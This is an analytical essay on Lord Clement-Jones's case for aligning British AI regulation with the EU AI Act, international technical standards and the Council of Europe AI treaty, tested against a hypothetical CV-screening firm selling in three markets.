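# Lord Clement-Jones on international AI governance and regulatory interoperability

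## Why he wants British AI rules to stay close to the EU AI Act

Lord (Tim) Clement-Jones is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber. He has argued for years that Britain needs a law on artificial intelligence and that it should fit with other countries' laws. He chaired the Lords committee on AI in 2017-18, co-founded and co-chairs the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (an informal body of MPs and peers), and speaks for his party on science, innovation and technology. A lawyer, he was London managing partner of the global law firm DLA Piper and still advises it on AI policy. He declared this interest in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026, reproduced from Hansard, the official record). New AI rules create work for such firms, though rules that match across borders would presumably create less.

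Regulatory interoperability means that different countries' rules fit together well enough that work done to meet one set largely counts towards another. Convergence means that different countries' rules or standards become more alike. Convergence is the obvious way to get interoperability, but two governments can also accept each other's risk assessments while their laws differ in many other respects.

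Britain has no general AI law. Under its sectoral approach, existing regulators each deal with AI in their own field. The medicines regulator handles AI in medicines, for example, and Ofcom handles chatbots that fall under the Online Safety Act. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out this approach in a 2023 White Paper, with principles for regulators to follow voluntarily. Labour, which took office in 2024, promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models but has not introduced them, and ministers now defend regulation "at the point of use". Clement-Jones wants cross-sectoral rules that apply to AI throughout the economy, including in fields with no regulator of their own, such as recruitment.

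### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, is risk-based, meaning that duties grow with the harm a use of AI could do. The European Commission describes four levels of risk in *AI Act*. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level, high-risk uses, carries the heaviest duties of any permitted use and includes software that sorts CVs, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Below that, some systems need only meet transparency rules, and most face no duties. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to their capabilities.

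The Act also binds companies outside the EU. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, says it applies globally to those who place AI on the EU market. A supplier in Manchester or California has to comply if it sells AI in Milan.

Much of the AI Act is not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing of October 2026, most of the bans have applied since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most other rules since 2 August 2026. The main exception is the high-risk duties, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed. This amending regulation, dated 8 July, took effect six days before the August date. Rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built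 into regulated products on 2 August 2028. They were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical specifications companies were supposed to follow. The same regulation added the ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and similar systems, which came into effect this month.

### The argument of July 2023

Early in 2023, before the Act became law, Clement-Jones told the London Futurists podcast that he was broadly pleased with it, because the riskier an application, the more diligence an organisation would have to show. According to the writer Calum Chace's account of the conversation, he also thought it important for national regimes to harmonise. Clement-Jones said Brexit had hurt British AI, because universities, then shut out of the EU's Horizon research programme, had lost a source of funding, and European researchers had become harder to recruit.

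In CXOTalk's *Responsible AI, Public Policy, and Social Impact*, an online interview on 21 July 2023, a viewer asked Lord Clement-Jones whether Brexit had complicated regulation or hurt Britain's ability to attract AI companies and people. He thought it had, and said he would much rather Britain were still regulating as one of 28 EU countries than outside the remaining 27.

His argument starts from Britain's small size relative to the EU. Britain has no more than 70 million people, he said, and the EU was already building a suite of rules for AI, social media and digital markets. He put the combined British and European market at well over 450 million consumers and predicted that developers would build for a market of that size. He thought it would be "crazy" for Britain to write "completely different rules", because companies would have to comply a second time to reach a fraction of the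 customers. Instead, he wanted an agreement with the EU that secured "quite a high degree of convergence".

Three days later, speaking in the Lords about British developers, he warned the government not to "fool them that they can operate in isolation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*. He said any firm with international ambitions would have to conform to the EU's coming legislation, and to adopt the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management standards if it wanted to avoid liability in American courts. On this view, British rules that ignored these foreign requirements would only add to the burden on such firms, which would have to meet them whatever Parliament did.

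In the interview, he also asked why an American company should set up in Britain if Paris or Berlin offered a bigger market and an easier supply of postgraduates from across the EU. In the same answer, he complained about "eye-watering" visa charges.

On 24 July he proposed to the Lords risk-based, cross-sectoral regulation, with extra rules for sectors such as financial services, underpinned by common standards of testing, impact assessment, audit and monitoring. He thought the White Paper offered "toothless exhortation" by sectoral regulators and nothing where no regulator existed. In his view, equality law might cover bias and data protection law might cover data, but he could find no existing duty to build in transparency or explainability, and liability for what an AI system does was very unclear.

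### What the argument proves

A Leeds firm that sells CV-sorting software in Germany, for example, will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027. Complying with a matching British law as well would cost it little, but different British rules would add a good deal to its costs. Without a British law, it would pay nothing extra. The market-size argument is therefore strong against different rules but weak against having no general AI law, which is Britain's current policy.

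Suppose the firm sells only to British employers. The AI Act does not apply to it, and a matching British law would impose new costs. Exports cannot justify those costs, so the case for the law has to rest on whether existing law adequately protects the people whose CVs the software rejects. Clement-Jones makes that case when he complains about patchy legal protection, and in his repeated claim that regulation builds the public trust on which adoption depends. In June 2026 he cited polling from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. It found that 89% of people want AI to have an independent regulator able to enforce its decisions, and that 48% are against loosening the rules to keep up with other countries. The second figure is much less decisive. These are domestic arguments, and they would be about as strong if the EU had never passed an AI Act.

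He has one good reply on the exporters. Matching EU rules would not be enough for the EU to accept British assessments. That would take an agreement, which he asked for in 2023, and it is hard to see what the EU would be recognising if Britain had no rules of its own. On 8 January 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he told peers that Britain was trailing the EU and South Korea, which have AI laws, Singapore, which has a framework for governing AI, and even China, which regulates generative AI offered to the public. The list works better as a complaint that Britain has little to bring to a negotiation than as an argument for convergence, since no country could converge on all four at once.

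Clement-Jones's ally Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer with his own AI regulation bill, sees the same pressure to align with the EU but welcomes it less. In *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, Holmes warned that without a British law, businesses looking for "a life raft" would simply align with the EU Act, and that this was not the best outcome Britain could get. A minister might answer that if exporters align voluntarily, Britain would get much of the interoperability without a statute.

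The point about Paris and Berlin is the weakest part of the argument. An American company selling to France comes under the AI Act whether it is based in Paris or London, so British AI rules make little difference to its access to the French market. The supply of postgraduates depends on visas and free movement, which no AI law would change. According to Chace's account, in early 2023 Britain probably still had more private technology companies worth over a billion dollars than any single EU country. The Act did not exist then, so this doesn't test the prediction, but it does suggest that other things matter more to where companies grow.

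Staying close to the Act is also difficult because the Act keeps changing. If Parliament had copied the Act's high-risk timetable in 2024, it would have had to revisit that timetable this summer. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the July amendments are largely cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. If she is right, the EU may well loosen the rules again. That possibility is a reason to wait, or to tie British law to the Act's general method but not its details.

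### How close he wants to be

Clement-Jones seems to prefer a general approach to regulating AI. In *AI, Digital Assets, and Public Trust*, his second CXOTalk interview, given alongside Holmes in about April 2025, he said that the EU had not got its Act completely right. He found it "too disjointed" because it treats large language models separately, when a single risk framework should apply to every form of AI. He said Britain was "rightly following its own path", provided that the path had risk-based guardrails and used much the same standards as everyone else. In 2023, by contrast, he had stressed the danger of diverging too much.

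Clement-Jones's criticism that the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models is disjointed is weaker than it looks, because risk tiers attach to uses and a general-purpose model has no single use when its developer releases it. That is a reason to regulate such models by capability. Clement-Jones raised a related problem himself in the January 2026 debate, when he interrupted the minister, Lord Leong, to ask whether focusing on the user was not "giving a free pass to general AI developers". The chapter he criticised addresses that problem by placing obligations on those developers.

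He rejects the EU's approach to copyright. The Labour government had proposed an exception that would let developers train AI models on copyright works unless the owners opted out, and in the 2025 interview he described this as Britain aligning itself with the EU. He opposed the exception because he thought opting out would be very difficult for creators, technically and in practice, and that developers of large models should not have a "free pass" over creative rights. Soon afterwards he became chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, so he also has an institutional stake in the question.

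He had already taken this position in his speech of 24 July 2023, when he called for a move towards common treatment of intellectual property and asked the minister to confirm that developers need permission to use creators' work and should pay for it. So he wanted common rules on copyright, provided they required licensing. By June 2026 he could point to 274 commercial licensing agreements between content providers and AI developers as proof that licensing works.

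By his own reasoning about Paris and Berlin, the exception could push AI training abroad. The AI Act applies where a product is sold, but copyright law applies where the copying happens, and a developer can copy somewhere else. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) recounts how the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, but had to drop that part of its claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Breese also reports the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claiming that British copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country at all. A lawyer she consulted called that an overstatement, since developers can license material and those who do not mainly risk a civil suit. Still, a country that insists on licences while its neighbour allows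 an opt-out gives developers a reason to train models next door. Clement-Jones evidently thinks creators' rights justify that risk, which is a defensible choice, but it means he weighs convergence against other goods.

The government has since moved slightly in his direction. On 18 March 2026 it announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but nothing has yet replaced it. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, pointed out that ministers had still not said what regulatory action they would take. Their reply of 27 August to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, promised only to look at best practice on disclosing training data.

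### The case for the point of use

Ministers defend their approach by arguing that AI is used in every sector, so its risks depend on what people do with it, and each sector's regulator knows those risks best. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government on 4 June 2026, added that regulators also understand competition in their markets, and that some existing laws, such as data protection, already apply to AI across sectors. In January the government had asked each of 19 regulators for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. Clement-Jones had cited the industry body techUK in 2023 as agreeing that regulation need not be the enemy of innovation, but on this point techUK sides with the government. Its witness Katherine Holden told a parliamentary inquiry that decisions about regulation should be made at sector level.

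Holmes pressed Lloyd on the two obvious weaknesses: what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how a citizen who encounters AI in health, tax and education can expect consistent treatment. In her reply, which Westminster Brief reproduces, Lloyd answered only the second question. She said consistency is not always the first principle, because an energy regulator has to consider decarbonisation and other regulators have other statutory duties. Her answer on consistency is reasonable, but it doesn't help the job applicant, because she didn't address fields with no competent regulator.

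It also does not deal with the developers. When Clement-Jones asked his "free pass" question in January, Leong answered that AI has several layers, from infrastructure to data to models, and that the government was still working out at which layer to regulate. Ten months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including some at the model layer, such as the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and of mandatory incident reporting. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said that the full range of interventions remained under consideration.

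The most recent ministerial argument against a British AI law starts from the same fact as Clement-Jones's case, that Britain is small. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his reasoning that the United States and China dominate the development of such models, so Britain can achieve little by legislating alone. Clement-Jones concludes instead that Britain should match the EU's rules. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company that already meets the AI Act in order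 to sell to the whole EU would lose little by meeting the same duties in Britain. Reynolds's warning applies most strongly to a duty that no larger market imposes.

### Building with Washington instead

In the debate of 4 June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Young of Acton also argued for shared international rules, but not the EU's. He urged ministers to drop the idea of a cross-sector regulator and negotiate a transnational framework that could be included in trade agreements. He suggested starting with the United States, as the leading developer of AI, and perhaps bringing in Switzerland. The framework would be based on the principles of the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech. He thought the EU's model put safety ahead of liberty and innovation "to far too great an extent", and he worried that red tape would favour large incumbents over start-ups that cannot afford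 compliance departments.

Young's plan is attractive because it courts the country where most of the leading models come from. But it would not help the firm in Leeds with its German customers, who would still need a product that complies with the AI Act. It is also unclear what Britain would be joining. Clement-Jones pointed out in 2025 that states such as California and Colorado were each writing their own rules while bills in Congress kept failing. The American approach was also shifting towards safety checks. Two days before Young spoke, as another peer reminded the House, President Trump had set up a federal framework for vetting powerful new models before release. When a viewer of the 2025 interview asked Clement-Jones to choose between Washington and Brussels, he called the choice "slightly a false dichotomy", saying that the standard-setters on both sides of the Atlantic were asking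 for much the same things.

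## Technical standards and the OECD principles as a bridge between legal systems

If standard-setters in Europe and America ask for much the same things, a company could do most of its safety work once and use it in both markets, whatever each legislature decides. Clement-Jones made common standards his main proposal for interoperability on 22 March 2024, when the Lords debated Holmes's AI bill. Clement-Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, asked how British developers could sell worldwide, and how their customers could trust what they bought, when Britain, the EU and the US regulate so differently. He called for an international agreement on common standards for risk and impact assessment, testing, audit, ethical design and consumer assurance, which he said would help business "irrespective of the level of obligation to adopt them in different jurisdictions".

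A technical standard is a published specification of good practice, written by a standards body and voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Governments that disagree about what the law should require can therefore still agree on what good practice is. In the same speech, Clement-Jones asked for legislation as well as standards, and wanted British law to cover developers and the organisations that adopt their systems.

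His book *Living with the Algorithm*, published the same month, covers similar ground. In an interview for an accountants' magazine, also titled *Living with the Algorithm*, Sinclair (2024) reports that Clement-Jones wrote the book with help from Coran Darling, an AI specialist at DLA Piper. Chng (2025), a technology lawyer in Singapore, says in *Book Review* that chapter 8 compares the EU, US and British approaches to regulation and discusses the role of international standards. The next chapter deals with China, and Sinclair quotes the book's warning against "a consistently hostile stance" to cooperating with it on safety and ethics. Chng liked the book but wished it were much longer than its 160 pages.

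### How a voluntary standard gains force

In a July 2023 CXOTalk interview, Clement-Jones said that litigation establishes norms in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body, publishes a framework for managing AI risk. When a system does harm, claimants point out in court that its developer ignored the framework, and the developer is held liable. Europeans, he said, tend to regulate before anyone sues. He considered both methods valid and thought both produced standards "which can be common".

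Clement-Jones expected that buyers would then spread the standards further. Businesses and governments would refuse to buy "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can explain, and consumer products would need a certificate such as the Kitemark, the British quality mark. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba would have to meet the standards to export, even if the Chinese government exempted its own systems.

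He overstated the American half of this. NIST's framework is voluntary, so ignoring it may help to show that a company was careless, but a claimant would normally still have to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Texas has since adopted a version of the mechanism in a law that took effect in January 2026. It gives a company pursued by the state's attorney general a defence if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework (DLA Piper, 2025). By rewarding companies for following a standard, Texas creates much the same incentive as the court penalties Clement-Jones expected for ignoring one.

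His contrast between the two continents has also held up fairly well. White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reports from a 2026 conference that American organisations rely on NIST's documents because they face differing state laws and no general federal one. Some European organisations argue that they cannot comply with the AI Act until they get the promised standards.

There is less sign of pressure from buyers. The British Standards Institution (BSI) reports in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that 65% of business leaders surveyed think AI has brought their organisation tangible benefits, but only 24% have a programme for governing it. A company with no such programme seems unlikely to demand a certificate from its suppliers. Governments could do more through their own purchasing, and Chng mentions that the book discusses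 procurement rules and contract clauses as ways to secure the quality of AI in public services.

### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) often works with the IEC, a sister body for electrical technology. Rhode (2024) explains in *The surprising role of voluntary standards in AI regulation* that experts reach consensus in national committees and then in international ones. According to an undated BSI slide deck, 37 countries take part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI and another 22 observe.

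Clement-Jones's most specific citation is to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an "AI management system" within an organisation (IEC, 2023), meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which a company controls its AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the company is run and doesn't guarantee that any particular product works well.

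NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offers guidance but no certification. It groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company following it decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out where and on whom a system will be used, tests the system, and acts on the results.

BSI, the British national standards body, sends experts to the international committees and publishes British editions of the resulting standards. BSI, the Alan Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory together provide the AI Standards Hub, which helps people find and understand AI standards. Clement-Jones told the Lords in 2024 that the Hub and BSI gave Britain a chance to play a much more positive role.

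Lord Clement-Jones could have said more about Britain's influence on European standards. Britain lost its vote on EU legislation with Brexit, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also admit countries outside the EU. BSI says British experts helped lead the drafting of the first European standard written to support the AI Act. Through standards, Britain can still influence the European rules its exporters have to follow, which it could not do by simply copying the Act.

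### The OECD's part

Standards are hard to share if countries do not mean the same thing by "AI". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, works on establishing a shared meaning. Clement-Jones was a founding member of its parliamentary group on AI. In his March 2024 speech, he said the OECD.AI expert group was heavily involved in a project to find common ground between the various standards.

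The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024, partly to deal with generative AI. *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* (2025) calls them the first intergovernmental standards on AI. They are not binding and are far more general than a technical standard. According to Clement-Jones, the British government built on them in 2022 when it proposed principles of safety, security, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress.

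Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, says that the organisation's definition of an AI system influenced an American statute, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. Without a common definition, a simple program for scoring job applicants might count as AI in one country and ordinary software in another. The OECD also has a framework that classifies AI systems by features such as their economic context, data, model design and task. A model that recommends films and one that ranks job applicants may be technically similar, but the framework separates them by context. Sheehan says this framework helped lay the foundation for NIST's.

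Sheehan says the OECD wants legal frameworks to be compatible but is not trying to harmonise them fully. This is a more modest aim than Clement-Jones's talk of convergence sometimes suggests. Sheehan also warns that standards without shared principles and definitions could make fragmentation worse. Even with shared principles and definitions, governments may agree that AI should be fair but disagree about which uses need strict controls. Clement-Jones conceded in 2023 that differences over what counts as high-risk were inevitable.

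### One screening tool in three markets

Suppose the Leeds firm sells its CV-sorting software, which gives each applicant a score, to employers in Britain, Germany and Colorado. Recruitment is a good test of the proposal because the harm is easy to see. *Living with the Algorithm*, the Law Gazette's review of Clement-Jones's book, lists recruitment software biased against certain candidates among the dangers.

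Using ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, the firm could do much of the work once for all three markets. It would put someone in charge of the risks, document what the tool is for and where it should not be used, and record the origin of its training data. It would test whether the tool gives similarly qualified men and women different scores, write instructions for human reviewers, and keep monitoring the results after each sale. Most of this documentation would be useful in all three markets, although their legal duties still differ.

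| Market | Main legal duties | What following a standard earns the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Data protection and equality law apply when AI helps to make decisions about jobs. There is no general AI law. | Possibly useful evidence of care, but no presumption that it has complied. |
| Germany | The AI Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027. They include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. | A presumption of conformity on quality management if it follows the European standard EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 earns none. |
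| Colorado | From 1 January 2027 the firm must give employers documentation on the tool's uses, limits, risks and training data. Employers must tell applicants about the tool, explain its role in a rejection and offer human review. | Help in preparing the documentation. The state has dropped a planned duty to run a risk programme aligned with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. |

Colorado came close to putting Clement-Jones's idea into law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required that risk programme, as LawFuel explains. But after what Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) calls sustained political and legal pressure, the state replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law is narrower. Under it, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), developers and employers can still be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, in proportion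 to their fault, and neither can use a contract to pass the liability on.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix many violations before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. This leaves less room for the litigation Clement-Jones described. A rejected applicant may have a discrimination claim but cannot sue the firm for poor documentation.

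Certificates may also not be accepted abroad, since a buyer in Denver or Berlin has to trust the auditor in Leeds. UKAS, which accredits British certification bodies, describes a consortium that promotes ISO/IEC 42001 and wants countries to recognise each other's AI certificates. Mutual recognition would save the firm repeated audits, but it would not remove any of the duties in the table.

### Which standards count under the AI Act

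Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Only a harmonised European standard can do that, after a reference to it is published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and the authorities have to prove otherwise.

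The Commission says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are "not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard. Roughly, ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation govern its AI well in general, while the European standard is for meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully fit the Act.

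The European standard is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management by providers of high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the reference. According to the European Parliament's October briefing, the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. For the Leeds firm, the presumption covers quality management but not yet the quality of its data or the accuracy of its scores.

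Progress on these standards has been slow. In May 2023 the European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Two months later, Clement-Jones told CXOTalk that it should be possible to move "fairly quickly" to standards for testing, impact assessment and monitoring, even internationally. More than three years after the request, only one of the ten areas has a harmonised standard.

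The Commission's decision also counts against his prediction, in the same interview, that European and American standards would end up "virtually identical". The EU considered an existing international standard and decided it needed its own. But the divergence is smaller than it sounds. BSI, which publishes British editions of both documents, says EN 18286 aligns with ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit the Act, and agreements between the standards bodies allow Europe to adopt them in full. A firm that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 system probably has a head start on EN 18286, but it must still check each European requirement.

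Relying on standards weakens democratic accountability, a problem Clement-Jones's speech did not address. A standard for "ethical design" may have to settle how large a gap between men's and women's scores is tolerable, which is partly a political question. BSI says civil society and human rights representatives helped to write EN 18286, but outsiders may still struggle to follow how the committees reach their decisions. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In his 2025 CXOTalk interview, Clement-Jones complained that British legislators do too little to oversee regulators. An international committee would be even harder for them to oversee.

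### Navrina Singh's objection

At a *Fortune* conference in London in May 2025, Clement-Jones called for quicker progress on international standards (Hogg, 2025, *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). Once countries share them, he argued, "it won't matter quite so much how you regulate by jurisdiction". He gave ISO/IEC 42001 as an example and said several companies were already adopting it.

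Navrina Singh, another panellist, doubted that such a general framework would be enough. She said its intention was great, but that it could not show what was happening inside a company's AI operations in a particular use. She thought companies that only wanted to "check the box" had already lost. Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, which sells an AI governance platform, so she has a commercial reason to say that a certificate is not enough. She still supported standards, and told the same conference that there was a "massive need" for standardisation and interoperability.

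Others who don't sell her product have made similar points. In its slides, the law firm CMS recommends ISO/IEC 42001 but cautions that the standard covers process, does not guarantee the quality of a system's outputs, and certifies a company only at one point in time. White quotes the OECD economist Luis Aranda, who praised standards but said they "don't tell you how to measure good". In the Leeds example, an auditor could confirm that the firm has a procedure for finding bias while the tool keeps marking down people who took time out to raise children.

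Clement-Jones took a firmer line in the Lords in January 2026. As Parallel Parliament records, he called for binding legislation with "clear mandates, not advisory powers", and said that ISO standards were a good basis for risk management, ethical design, testing, training, monitoring and transparency. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that data protection and equality law already protect people when AI is used in decisions about jobs. He also promoted the government's plan for trusted third-party assurance (independent checks on AI systems). Ministers therefore accept much of what Clement-Jones says about checking AI, and disagree with him mainly about whether to make it compulsory.

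Singh's objection would still stand if Parliament made ISO/IEC 42001 mandatory. More firms would have a management system, but the auditor would still not know whether the Leeds tool was marking down parents. A test designed for recruitment software would help, with a regulator able to demand the results. The extra sector rules that Clement-Jones wants leave room for this, and he complained in a 2024 speech that the workplace had no effective regulator. The European standards on data quality and accuracy should also get closer to how a system performs, but they are among those still unfinished.

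His claim about jurisdictions is roughly half right. Common standards would save the Leeds firm from writing three risk assessments and running three sets of tests, but they would not determine whether a rejected applicant in Denver, Berlin or Leeds gets an explanation, or whom that applicant can sue.

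## The Council of Europe treaty and his campaign for ratification

Standards do not settle whether a rejected job applicant gets an explanation and has somewhere to complain. The Framework Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on how AI may affect human rights and democracy, addresses both questions. Britain signed it in 2024, and Lord Clement-Jones has repeatedly asked ministers when they will ratify it.

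The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. European governments founded it in 1949 to uphold human rights, as Computer Weekly explains in *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, and it now has 46 member states. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which has its own court in Strasbourg. Britain remained a member after leaving the EU, and by August 2025 it had signed 151 of the organisation's conventions, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Council of Europe* (2025). The AI treaty is therefore a way for Britain to share rules with other European countries from outside the EU.

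A Council of Europe committee drafted the treaty between June 2022 and March 2024, according to a European Commission proposal on EU Monitor. The EU, the United States, Canada and Japan joined the negotiations. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

### What governments have to do

The treaty places duties on governments, which then decide what to require of companies. For most of its principles, a government must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, and the word "maintain" lets it argue that its existing laws are enough.

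Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must reflect the severity and likelihood of harm and include documentation and monitoring throughout a system's life. Testing before first use is required only "where appropriate". Governments must also consider whether any uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty itself bans none.

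Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk. The articles on remedies are more specific. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, these articles require documentation of how it works and how it is used, in enough detail for the people affected to contest its decisions. Those people must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

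The treaty's exemptions are broad. It does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt unless testing could interfere with people's rights, so the treaty has little bearing on how a developer trains a new model.

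### The choice on private companies

Article 3 treats public bodies and private companies differently. If a city council buys the Leeds firm's CV-sorting software, the treaty applies in full because the council is a public authority. If a supermarket buys the same software, the government must still "address" the risks, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

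Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway has said it will apply the obligations to private companies, and Ukraine has opted for other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU will apply them through its AI Act. The database lists no declaration from Britain, so Britain will have to make one if it ratifies.

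The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly disliked this compromise and regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports.

### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

A government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, but it is legally bound only once it ratifies. In Britain, ministers normally have to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they can ratify it.

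In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the treaty. Fifteen were Council of Europe members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others were the EU, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay. The EU had ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 and was still the only signatory to have done so.

The treaty takes effect a little over three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty therefore cannot come into force before February 2027, and will probably take much longer.

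No EU country has signed separately. Unless more countries sign, the three required member states will have to come from the fifteen that already have. Britain has the largest economy of the fifteen, and its ratification would count towards the three, which is a good argument for not waiting to see what others do.

### His speech of 20 March 2025

In a Lords debate on the ECHR's 75th anniversary, recorded in Hansard's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), Clement-Jones said the AI treaty leaves the ECHR in place and aims to "extend its protections into the digital age". He argued that AI systems were already making decisions about people's privacy, liberty and dignity, and that people therefore needed new protections.

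He said the treaty requires governments to consider "society-scale effects" before anyone deploys a system, and he particularly valued this. He wished the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, took the same approach. His point is strong for software like the Leeds firm's, because a biased tool can reject thousands of applicants before anyone complains, and most of them will never find out why they were turned down.

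But a framework, he said, "is only as good as its implementation". He quoted a Ministry of Justice report to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, which promised that existing laws and measures "will be enhanced" once Britain had ratified the treaty and brought it into effect. He then asked the government:

- how it would amend UK law to align with the treaty
- what extra resources and powers regulators would get
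- how it would monitor the effects of AI on vulnerable groups.

These were the right questions, because the treaty leaves almost all the detail to national governments. His account of the treaty was too generous, though. He told peers that its principles ensured AI systems "cannot operate as black boxes", but Article 8 requires only adequate transparency, and a government could decide that quite a limited explanation is adequate. The comparison with the ECHR is also limited, because someone who thinks a government has violated their ECHR rights can eventually take it to the court in Strasbourg, and the AI treaty creates no such right.

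### Asking for a date

Ministers had avoided giving a timetable from the start. On 15 October 2024, the science minister Lord Vallance told the Lords that the government would bring the treaty forward "in the usual way" but that "it will not happen overnight" (Hansard, 2024). Earl Russell, another Liberal Democrat, asked whether Labour's promised AI bill would implement the treaty, and Vallance replied that the bill was "a different proposition".

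On 3 February 2026, Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify the Council of Europe treaty and what the plans were for implementing it, according to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence* (2026). Baroness Lloyd had told the Lords the previous week that the treaty would establish "a clear international baseline", which he called "fine words". He said the treaty placed "binding duties" on the UK to make AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, along with more specific obligations on risk management, transparency, accountability and remedies.

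Lord Leong answered neither question. He said AI risks cross borders and listed the international bodies Britain works with, including the Council of Europe, but did not mention ratification.

Narayan, the AI minister, was more forthcoming three weeks later. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne asked him what stood in the way. Narayan saw "no significant obstacles" but said the work was "pretty extensive". Swayne then asked how the government would extend the treaty's duties to all private companies. Narayan said that whether it would do so was "still an open question", so nearly 18 months after signing, the government had not settled the main choice the treaty gave it.

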